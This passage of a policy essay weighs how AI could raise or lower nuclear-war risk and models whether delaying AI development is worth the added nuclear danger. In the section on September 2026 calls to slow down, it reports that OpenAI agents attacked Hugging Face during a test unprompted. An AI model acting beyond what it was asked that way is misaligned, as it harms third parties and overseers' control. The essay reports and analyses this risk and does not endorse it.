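A secure second strike depends on hiding submarines in a huge, noisy ocean and moving missile trucks between satellite passes. AI could weaken both protections by combining signals that are too faint or too numerous for people to sort, such as tiny temperature changes in the water, a submarine's wake, or pictures from hundreds of satellites. Groups of underwater drones could also follow submarines through the narrow waters they must cross, as Chinese analysts have discussed. If a state believed it could find and destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons, striking first in a crisis would look much less suicidal.

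"Nearly all" is a demanding standard, however. Suppose a country has eight missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one before it fires. If those chances are independent, the attacker sinks all eight only 43 per cent of the time, and a single surviving American submarine carries around 90 warheads. Britain is more vulnerable because it usually has only one armed submarine on patrol. Everyone's submarines would also be more vulnerable if a new detection method worked on all of them at once.

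Countries can also use AI to hide their submarines. The Modern War Institute essay predicts a faster version of the old contest between hiding and finding them, in which drones imitate the sound of a submarine and fake signals fill the attacker's sensors. Any lead might be brief and hard to measure. This could make an attacker hesitate, since it could never be sure it had found every submarine. But a government that feared its submarines were visible might put more missiles on high alert or loosen control over who can fire them, which would raise the nuclear risk even if the submarines were safe.

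### Arms racing

An AI race could also raise the nuclear danger. China has deterred the United States for decades with far fewer warheads, but AI Frontiers writes that policymakers tend to see AI as a contest in which coming second means losing all control over events, perhaps permanently. They also cannot count a rival's AI as they count missiles. In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had more missiles, and the United States built missiles to close this "missile gap". A government that wrongly believed it was behind in AI could build more warheads or rush poorly tested software into its forces.

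It is unclear how much this adds to the nuclear danger. Arms races don't reliably end in war, and the largest one in history didn't. China's nuclear build-up and the end of New START also have causes largely unrelated to AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) adds that the important factor is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, and they do so much more slowly than the technology changes. That would give governments some years to notice a mistake.

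### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

Cotton-Barratt considers an "AI takeoff", a period when AI automates scientific and technological research, making progress much faster. He starts from the work of the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states ever fight. War is destructive, so some peaceful deal should always leave both sides better off than war would. Fearon argued that states miss such deals mainly because they cannot trust each other's promises or because they hide what they know about their own strength.

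Today, states keep many promises because a government that breaks its word, or attacks, can expect punishment later. An AI takeoff could remove that expectation. If one state were about to gain weapons that nobody could resist, it might offer its rivals a generous share of the benefits, and everyone would be better off if they accepted. But once it had the weapons, nothing would force it to keep its promise. A rival that foresaw this might see attacking early as its last chance. The leading state could also have a reason to attack, if new technology favoured the attacker and that state wanted to stop others from catching up.

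Faster progress would also give each government more secrets to keep and more of other governments' secrets to worry about. Leaders might misjudge a situation with no precedent, or hold out for a better deal than they could get. Cotton-Barratt therefore distinguishes the danger that no peaceful arrangement would be in everyone's interest from the danger that one would exist but leaders would fail to find it in time. He thinks the second is probably easier to prevent, by explaining the situation to leaders early and agreeing how to share both power over AI and the profits from it.

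A simple model shows what a frightened state would have to believe. Let *s* be the value of what it has now, *w* the value of what an attack would leave it, and *q* the chance that the rival will otherwise gain an unbeatable lead and take everything. If attacking would stop the rival, it looks better than waiting when

$$q > 1-\frac{w}{s}$$

If nuclear retaliation would leave an attacking state with a tenth of what it has, attacking would make sense only if its leaders were more than 90 per cent sure of losing everything otherwise. Few leaders could be that sure, especially about a technology whose progress is hard to see. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust, and the Modern War Institute essay points out that advanced AI would leave no such trace. States that fall behind also rarely lose everything, as the Soviet Union's survival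 through the years of American nuclear monopoly showed.

A much lower risk of losing everything would be enough to justify a smaller attack. If leaders thought that bombing a few data centres would leave them 70 per cent of what they have, they would need to see only a 30 per cent chance of losing everything by not attacking. Sabotage or a limited strike that escalates is therefore a more believable route to nuclear war than a sudden all-out attack.

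Cotton-Barratt's reasoning is theoretical, and he puts no probability on such a war. The argument matters most if AI progress is very fast, because slower change would give states time to adjust and bargain. He is unsure whether war, permanent dictatorship or AI that escapes human control is the greatest danger from AI.

### How AI could lower the danger

Better software might prevent some false alarms. A program that compared radar tracks with published launch notices could have identified the Norwegian rocket of 1995 within seconds. Developers could also train software to recognise sunlight on clouds, the probable cause of Petrov's alarm.

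If AI reduces false alarms, the risk of a mistaken launch may not fall, because people take rare alarms more seriously. Suppose a real attack has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening each year, and a false alarm reaches the president once every ten years. About 2 per cent of alarms are then real. If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, 17 per cent are real, and the president has good reason to take each one more seriously. The risk of a mistaken launch falls only if the president's likelihood of launching in response to an alarm rises less than tenfold. That is likely if leaders can wait out an attack, and less likely if they believe they must launch their missiles within minutes.

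AI could also help governments check each other's arsenals. In 2021 researchers found around 300 new missile silos in China by studying commercial satellite pictures, and software could search every known base this way each day. Satellite pictures can't show how many warheads a missile carries, so a treaty limiting warheads would still need on-site inspectors, and governments don't want them to see secret designs. Cotton-Barratt suggests AI inspectors that would examine sensitive information and reveal only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a missile carries more than three warheads.

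Both sides of an arms control treaty would have to trust that nobody had tampered with an AI inspector. Engineers have worked for decades on simpler verification devices, and trust has been a large part of the difficulty. Monitoring mobile launchers closely enough to count them could also reveal their locations. It might therefore help verify a treaty but make a first strike easier to plan, unless the treaty limited how often and how precisely each side could look.

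In a crisis, AI could translate messages, point out wording that the other side might misread and search for compromises that tired officials had missed. It could not make a leader believe a message, and convincing fakes would give leaders more reason for doubt. Secure, well-tested lines between governments would therefore matter more. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline between the United States and China for incidents involving AI, according to The Straits Times (*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, September 2026). If a fault caused an AI system to break into a nuclear command network, its owner could use the hotline to explain this within minutes, though the other side might not believe the explanation.

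Cotton-Barratt expects the dangers to arrive before such tools are good enough and trusted enough to use. That seems right for AI inspectors, which need a treaty and years of joint testing. But one country could start matching radar tracks to launch notices on its own, without either.

### What governments have promised

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the American wording. An American law for the 2025 financial year also calls for keeping a human in the loop. By August 2026, all the nuclear powers except Israel and North Korea had promised human control in some form, according to Jensen and colleagues. The Modern War Institute essay calls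 Russia's position more ambiguous than the American and Chinese ones because of Perimeter and a planned nuclear-armed underwater drone.

Governments have been less willing to accept wider rules. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that the United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against. They may have objected partly because the text covers the whole network as well as the final decision. In October 2026 India told a UN disarmament debate that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

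The latest American-Chinese understanding dates from November 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. This covers more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. China's state news agency published a looser version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both versions).

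These are political statements, and Perry World House notes that governments have not formally committed to barring AI from making launch decisions. It still considers AI one of the more promising subjects for nuclear agreements, because worry about AI has kept governments talking while traditional arms control has stalled.

The wording of governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches leaves a larger gap than the lack of a treaty. Herbert Lin of Stanford University notes that governments rarely make clear whether "a human in the loop" covers the assessment of early warnings. If software reported an attack and a president had four minutes to approve a launch, that would still satisfy every promise made so far about the launch decision. Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words for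 different levels of automation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, his American counterpart in *Advancing human control of military AI*, would add a rule that only humans may start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system.

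## What the nuclear baseline implies for the risk from advanced AI

Nuclear war is part of the baseline risk, the risk of catastrophe that would exist without advanced AI. The total risk is the chance of a catastrophe from either the baseline or AI, and the added risk is the total minus the baseline. Let *b* be the baseline risk over some period and *a* the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in the same period. If the two are independent, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so the added risk is *a*(1 − *b*).

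A nuclear hazard of 0.2 per cent a year amounts to about 18 per cent over a century. If AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in that century, the total risk would be about 26 per cent. AI would add 8 percentage points rather than 10 because both catastrophes would happen in about 2 per cent of cases. AI's contribution would be negligible only if the nuclear baseline were close to 100 per cent, and no estimate for this century is anywhere near that.

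Even the 2-point discount is doubtful. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would leave about four billion people, and the war would not make AI any less dangerous to them.

The existing risk from nuclear weapons does not by itself justify adding a risk from AI. A world that already faces one risk has just as much reason to avoid another. Having lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years doesn't show that the nuclear risk is acceptable, let alone that a second risk would be. The nuclear risk can justify taking a risk with AI only if AI would reduce the nuclear risk.

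The formula also assumes that the two dangers don't affect each other, which is doubtful because AI might affect warning systems and submarines. *Today's AI Threat*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares AI more to nuclear winter than to nuclear war, on the grounds that AI would do harm through disruption that spreads across global systems. If so, much of the danger from AI would come through existing weaknesses, and adding the two risks as if they were separate would give a poor estimate of the total risk.

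### Macias's argument for building AI quickly

Macias (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, makes the most direct claim that nuclear danger counts in favour of AI. He argues that a financial crash or a border dispute doesn't threaten civilisation by itself, but it makes war more likely, and a war can become nuclear. If the risk of nuclear war never falls, an accident or a political failure will sooner or later start one.

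Macias sees two ways out of the nuclear danger. One is gradual pacification, as wealth comes to depend more on skills than on land and the elites of different countries grow closer. He thought this was working from 1991 until the mid-2010s. Then Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership with personal rule and Russia became aggressive, which convinced Macias that human institutions make too many mistakes to be trusted with nuclear weapons for long.

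His other way out is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as people. He expects a superhuman AGI to predict events better than any government, propose better political solutions and have no national interest. He thinks countries that followed its advice would gain a decisive advantage. He therefore calls accelerationism, the policy of developing technology as fast as possible, "the only prudent strategy", and challenges anyone who wants to ban AGI to propose another way out.

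The argument is weak where it assumes that a clever adviser would end the nuclear hazard. Nuclear-armed governments would still have to follow the advice, and each would have reason to distrust an adviser built by a rival. A decisive advantage for one country might also tempt another to attack before it is too late. Macias says even AI short of AGI could speed up other protections, such as missile shields and synthetic food. Synthetic food would help after a war, but a good missile shield would weaken an enemy's ability to retaliate and could make a first strike more tempting.

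### Wagner's reply and the societies left after a war

In a comment replying to Macias, Jackson Wagner accepted that nuclear war might be a leading cause of early death. A 45-year-old has about a 0.5 per cent chance of dying in a given year, so a 0.2 per cent annual risk of dying in a nuclear war could make it the largest single cause. But he thought AI might be a larger cause over the following thirty years. A nuclear hazard of 0.5 per cent a year adds up to about 14 per cent over that period, and Wagner wasn't sure that the risk of an AI catastrophe was any lower.

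He also thought that a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might eventually kill everyone. Even if each had a 15 per cent chance of killing a given person by 2053, he would not exchange the nuclear risk for the AI risk. He preferred to accept another decade of nuclear risk for more time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

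Macias conceded that even the worst nuclear winter wouldn't kill everybody, but he expected it to be followed by military aristocracies, totalitarian states like North Korea and large areas of anarchy, all competing for nuclear supremacy. If recovery took 1,000 years and a major nuclear war came every 150 years, each war would come before humanity had recovered from the last. If one of those states eventually built AGI, he thought it would build it for war. He concluded that humanity was unlikely to have better builders of AGI than the democracies of 2023.

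Wagner agreed that nuclear wars would probably make civilisation more warlike and its recovery less reassuring, but he did not think this was a reason to hurry AI development. He suggested pausing for a few years to write regulations, then spending a decade on alignment while developing AI more deliberately. He proposed that better institutions, such as governments that rely partly on prediction markets, could be another way out of the nuclear danger. He thought China and Russia, which had adopted forms of capitalism to keep up with richer rivals, might copy a better political system too. Macias doubted that their rulers would allow it.

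Macias offers no evidence that every surviving society would be a tyranny, and the Black Death was followed by opposite changes in different parts of Europe. His trap is also easier to escape than it looks. About 81 years separate the first nuclear weapons from today's AI. If major wars occurred once every 150 years on average, a rebuilt society that developed at the same pace would have a 58 per cent chance of getting from the bomb to advanced AI without such a war.

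His point about who builds AGI is stronger. A garrison state that had just fought a nuclear war would probably be a worse developer than today's companies and governments. But this only supports building AGI before the next nuclear war, so how much haste it justifies depends on how likely a war is during the delay.

Macias also argued that an AI that destroyed the alien civilisation that built it would go on to spread through the galaxy, so the absence of any sign of one suggests that nuclear war destroys more civilisations than AI does. Wagner replied, citing Robin Hanson, that a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light would give almost no warning of its arrival, in which case the absence of signs is little evidence either way.

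### What a two-year delay would cost

Suppose the chance of a very large nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, and that AI, once built safely, would end this risk. Assume also that such a war would kill half of humanity and have a 2 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe, for example through permanent tyranny or a failure to rebuild, and that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. These inputs are invented, though the annual chance of nuclear war is within the range of published estimates for a war of that size.

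Delaying AI by two years then adds about 1 percentage point to the risk of nuclear war. This raises the risk of death for a person now alive by about 0.5 points, since the war would kill half of humanity. It raises the risk of existential catastrophe by only 0.02 points, since 2 in 100 such wars would cause one. Each point that the delay takes off AI risk lowers both of these risks by a full point. The delay therefore benefits people now alive if it cuts AI risk by more than about 0.5 points, and improves humanity's chance of long-run survival if it cuts AI risk by more than about 0.02 points.

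More generally, a delay of *T* years pays if it reduces AI risk by more than

$$T \times h \times e \times L$$

where *h* is the annual hazard of nuclear war, *e* is the share of that hazard that AI would remove, and *L* is the loss from a war, measured either as the share of people killed or as the chance that it is an existential catastrophe. This is an approximation for small risks. If AI risk starts at 10 per cent, the exact threshold for people now alive is 0.45 points.

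The table changes one input at a time for the two-year delay. Each figure is the reduction in AI risk, in percentage points, needed to make the delay worthwhile.

| Assumption | For people now alive | For long-run survival |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear hazard is 0.05% a year | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| War has a 20% chance of being an existential catastrophe | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| War is certain to be an existential catastrophe | 0.5 | 1 |
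| AI would halve the hazard | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI would not change the hazard | 0 | 0 |

If AI would not reduce the nuclear hazard, delaying it by two years would add no nuclear risk, and any reduction in AI risk would make the delay worthwhile. If AI would make nuclear war more likely, a delay would help even if it did not make AI safer. Macias's case for haste therefore holds only if AI would remove a good part of the nuclear danger, and he mostly assumes that it would.

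The fourth row assumes the most extreme version of his pessimism about post-war societies, that every nuclear war would permanently ruin humanity's future. Even then, a two-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut AI risk by more than one percentage point.

Giving up AGI is a different choice, because the nuclear danger would go on indefinitely. With the same inputs, a person with 40 years left would lose about 5 per cent of those years, on average, to the risk of nuclear war. If ending that risk were the only benefit of AGI, building AGI would be worthwhile for that person only if the chance of an AI catastrophe were below about 5 per cent. In terms of humanity's long-run survival, a 10 per cent AI risk would equal the existential risk from about 1,050 years of nuclear danger.

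Nuclear war is a state risk, a danger that lasts as long as the world stays in some condition. Building superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, the one-off danger of moving to a new condition. In a 2021 model by Binder, the best time to build superintelligence is when the chance of a safe outcome is improving, in proportion, no faster than the state risk accumulates. With the inputs above, nuclear war brings an existential risk of only 0.01 per cent a year, so it would be worth waiting while another year of safety work cut AI risk by more than about 0.01 percentage points, which could be a very long time.

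*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* nevertheless finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. If nuclear war were the only other danger, accepting a 3 per cent risk would make sense only once another year's work would remove less than about a three-hundredth of that risk. The gamble looks better if other state risks, such as engineered diseases, are much larger. It also suggests that selfish actors should accept greater AI risks than humanity as a whole should, which fits the gap between the table's two columns. A leader who cares mainly about their own survival has more to fear than humanity does from a nuclear war that humanity would survive.

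### Estimates of an AI catastrophe

A two-year delay can reduce AI risk by half a percentage point only if the risk is at least that large. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 1 in 10, a hundred times his figure for nuclear war. On his estimates, ending the direct existential risk from nuclear war would lower the combined risk only from 10.09 to 10 per cent, although he also thought great-power war made other dangers worse.

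The largest recent survey comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

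The researchers disagreed widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them answered 1 per cent or less and another quarter answered 25 per cent or more. Only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The question also covers futures in which humans survive but are disempowered, so the answers don't fit the delay example, which assumes that an AI catastrophe kills everyone.

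Some people inside those companies give estimates at least as high, and for shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss in a series of filmed interviews whose makers admit that their sample is unrepresentative (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*).

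Estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent when the audience at a Harvard debate was asked a version of the AI Impacts question. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried already. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 was only 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. The superforecasters still rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and the AI experts' figure for AI was about five times the nuclear experts' figure for nuclear weapons. These forecasts predate the rapid progress in AI of the past four years, so they may be out of date.

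Estimates for smaller disasters are higher but are weak evidence about extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk to have more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The threshold for a catastrophe was around a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a run of costly cyberattacks could meet it without killing anyone.

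Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that nobody can check them like a weather forecast. The 81 years without a nuclear war at least rule out a very high constant annual risk of one, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence, which nobody has built. Still, a lack of data is no reason to assume that the risk is low, and anyone deciding how fast to build has to act on some estimate, even a rough one.

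In the delay example, the choice of estimate for AI risk can change whether a delay is worthwhile. If the risk is 10 per cent, two years of safety work would have to remove only a twentieth of it to benefit people now alive, and a five-hundredth to benefit humanity in the long run. If the risk is 0.38 per cent, even removing all of it would not make up for the extra nuclear risk to people now alive, though removing about a twentieth would still be enough to improve humanity's long-run prospects.

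### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Ending the nuclear danger would be only part of what a successful superintelligence offered. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and that success would give them 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the chance that AI kills everyone is *x*, building it at once raises life expectancy when

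$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Those limits compare building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers could then test the real system. He therefore often favours moving quickly to that point and pausing for some months or years before full deployment.

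Nuclear war hardly changes this result. Bostrom's basic model gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, and the risk of nuclear war in the delay example would add a tenth of that, 0.25 per cent a year. But his constant rate overstates the harm from short delays. The 170,000 daily deaths amount to about 0.75 per cent of the population a year, less than a third of the rate in his model, because most people are not yet old. At the real rate, about 1.5 per cent of people would die during a two-year delay and miss the chance of a cure. With the nuclear risk added, the delay would have to cut AI risk by about 2 percentage points to leave people now alive no worse off, assuming a safe AI would have ended both kinds of death immediately.

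In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He writes in the forum version that he set aside an analysis of which timing would best protect humanity's long-run survival, and that it might never get done. The omission matters because a longer wait looks far better when judged by long-run survival. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Many of Bostrom's results fit that reading, though the pauses he recommends before deployment do not.

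The paper also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI made a dangerous leap afterwards. Governments might accuse each other of cheating. In the delay example, any of these could prevent the two-year wait from reducing AI risk at all.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

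On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their AI models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could leave safety work behind. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

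He proposes three steps. Each leading company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He believes that even "an extra year or two" for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, though he does not want to halt development.

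That is about the length of the delay in the example. If Amodei is right about how much could be done in that time, the added nuclear risk is a weak objection to his plan. He runs Anthropic, which sells AI, so he has an interest in rejecting a complete halt and perhaps in supporting rules that would slow his competitors. But slower progress could also reduce Anthropic's revenue.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023, when Wagner wanted one, would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Bostrom similarly expects safety work to speed up once the real system exists. If they are right, a two-year pause now would improve safety more than one in 2023 would have, for the same nuclear risk.

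Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the plan and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed it, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Irving thinks the plan asks too little, since companies could stop on their own. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Alberto describes both reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

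In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export restrictions on advanced chips.

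Those two aims could conflict. A slowdown that both countries trusted might ease the fear that one was about to gain an unbeatable lead. But if China saw the slowdown as a way to keep China behind, the dispute could make war more likely. In the example of a two-year delay, doubling the nuclear hazard during that time would double the reduction in AI risk needed to justify the delay, to about 1 percentage point for people now alive and 0.04 points for humanity's long-run survival.

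## Whether the world could return to a pre-industrial state

Slowing AI down would leave nuclear arsenals in place. A more drastic response to both dangers would be to give up the industry that makes them possible and aim for a pre-industrial equilibrium, a lasting state in which the world has no mechanised industry and few enough people for pre-industrial farming to feed. The world might reach this state by agreement, because a powerful state forced it on the others, or because industry collapsed without anyone choosing it.

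A return to pre-industrial life is easy to confuse with two milder aims. Governments could freeze technology at today's level, or they could abolish nuclear weapons while keeping industry and continuing to invent. A freeze would stop AI from becoming more capable, but it would do little about nuclear war, because the weapons already exist.

### How many people could eat

The world had about one billion people in 1800 and has about 8.3 billion now. Much of the growth depended on nitrogen fertiliser. Crops need nitrogen, and most cannot take it from the air, so farmers in 1800 relied on manure and on plants such as clover and beans that add nitrogen to the soil. Since 1913 factories have made ammonia for fertiliser with the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas.

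Published estimates of how many people are fed by nitrogen fertiliser from the Haber-Bosch process tend to agree, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed*. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated that 44 per cent of humanity depended on it in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. Our World in Data still puts the share at just under half. At 48 per cent, that is about four billion people today.

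Fewer people than that would starve without it, because many could survive on grain that now goes to animals. But the other half of humanity also depends on industry. Its food comes largely from farms with diesel tractors and electric pumps, and often travels hundreds of kilometres by lorry or ship.

Pre-industrial farming could now support more people than were alive in 1800, because farmers then worked less land and had poorer varieties of many crops. If hand tools, animals and today's better seeds could feed three billion people, a fast return would still kill 5.3 billion, the same number as the worst published estimate of famine deaths after a nuclear war. If they could feed only one billion, it would kill 7.3 billion. These deaths would be close to certain, whereas the war that the return was meant to prevent may never happen.

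### A slow return through low birth rates

Nobody would have to starve if the population shrank first. At a decline of 1 per cent a year, the time needed to get from 8.3 billion people to one billion is

$$t = \frac{\ln 8.3}{-\ln 0.99} \approx 210 \text{ years}$$

The table shows how long a return to a pre-industrial state would take at different speeds, and the chance of a very large nuclear war in that time. It uses annual risks of 0.05 and 0.5 per cent for such a war, roughly the range of most estimates. The birth rates are approximate and assume that a generation lasts 30 years.

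| Annual decline | Children per woman | Years to one billion | Chance of war at 0.05% a year | Chance of war at 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.8 | 420 | 19% | 88% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 210 | 10% | 65% |
| 2% | 1.1 | 105 | 5% | 41% |

Much of Europe already has a birth rate at or below 1.5 children per woman, but the whole world would have to stay at that rate for two centuries, and its population is still growing. Shrinking only to three billion people would take about 100 years at a decline of 1 per cent a year, with a 40 per cent chance of war in that time at the higher hazard rate.

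If the population shrank by 1 per cent a year, after some decades a quarter or more of all people would be over 65, compared with about a tenth now. Pre-industrial farming needs most of the workforce in the fields, and an ageing society that gave up its tractors would have few young people to do that work.

The figures in the table assume that governments keep their nuclear weapons until the end of the transition, which would be foolish. They could dismantle them in the first few decades, while they still had the factories to do it safely. Disarmament would then remove most of the nuclear danger long before the last power station closed, and the rest of the transition would seem to add little except to make rearmament harder.

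### The advantage of keeping industry

Any state that gave up its industry would be unable to defend itself against a state that didn't. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 men and lost about 50. A modern army would have an even greater advantage over one with muskets. Bostrom suggests that Europe's ocean-going ships and weapons could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, even though Europeans invented them.

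An agreement would therefore have to hold everywhere. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping to it in any year, and they decided independently, the chance that all would keep to it for fifty years would be less than 1 in 10,000. In practice, their decisions would affect each other. Governments might find it easier to comply if everyone else did, but if one country secretly built a steelworks, all its neighbours would have a reason to build their own.

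Individuals would also be tempted to break a ban on industrial technology. Bostrom considers an action that benefits each person who takes it but devastates civilisation if half of humanity takes it. He guesses that a gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world. A farmer who hid a small tractor or bought a few sacks of smuggled fertiliser would gain far more. Each violation would do almost no harm alone, which would make it harder to persuade anyone to stop.

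Someone would have to enforce a ban on industry. Inspectors on horseback could not find a hidden factory on another continent in time, and soldiers with muskets could not close it if its owners had made machine guns. The enforcers would need satellites or aircraft, radios, fuel and modern weapons, as well as the mines and factories that supply them. One industrial power would then rule a world of farmers. It might well keep nuclear weapons, and its subjects could not remove it if it became a tyranny.

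A state also could not impose such a ban on nuclear-armed rivals without a very high risk of starting the war it wanted to avoid. Deterrence works best when a government is defending something vital, and a government about to lose its power stations, its army and most of its people would have little reason not to use its nuclear weapons.

### Bostrom's case against halting technology

Freezing technology would avoid the famine, but Bostrom calls a general halt "exceedingly unpromising". He defines technology broadly enough to include scientific ideas and ways of organising people, so a complete halt would require nearly everyone to stop inventing, which he doesn't think is realistic. Even if it could be done, he thinks it would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently.

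That last objection is strongest against a permanent halt. A fifty-year freeze would mean giving up a great deal but would leave the long-run future open. His broad definition also makes the halt look harder than it needs to be, since a government worried about weapons has no reason to ban new ways of running a hospital.

Bostrom's milder proposal, to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, would help with nuclear weapons only if adequate protection against them is possible, and he suspects it may not be. In his terms, a vulnerability closes only when protective technology makes the damage tolerable or when people lose the ability to cause it. If he is right about nuclear weapons, technological regress is the only way to close that vulnerability for good. Without regress, the world could be safe only if political arrangements kept the weapons from being used.

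### What would survive a collapse

A collapse would require neither consent nor policing, but its effects might not last. The people best placed to judge mostly expect survivors to rebuild industry eventually, unless a shortage of easily reached fuel stops them. Survivors would also inherit much of what they would need to build a nuclear weapon.

Modern warheads would not stay usable for long. Most of them contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the fission explosion so that it can set off the second stage. Tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years, so the fraction left after *t* years is

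$$f = 2^{-t/12.3}$$

Only about 6 per cent of the tritium in a nuclear warhead remains after 50 years, and less than half of one per cent after a century. Governments regularly replace it with tritium made in nuclear reactors. If the reactors stopped, most warheads would lose much of their explosive power within a decade or two. Their batteries, electronics and chemical explosives would also decay, and the missiles would probably become useless before the warheads did.

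The fissile material in nuclear weapons lasts far longer than the tritium used to boost many of them. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 97 per cent of it would remain after a thousand years, and the loss of uranium-235 would be negligible. The world holds more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for tens of thousands of simple fission bombs. The bombs dropped on Japan contained no tritium, so its decay would not prevent survivors' descendants from making similar ones.

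A society that recovered the machine tools and physics of the 1940s could dig up an old store of fissile material instead of producing its own, which is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons might then arrive earlier in the second industrial age than they did in the first, before anyone had satellites to detect a launch or submarines to protect a retaliatory force.

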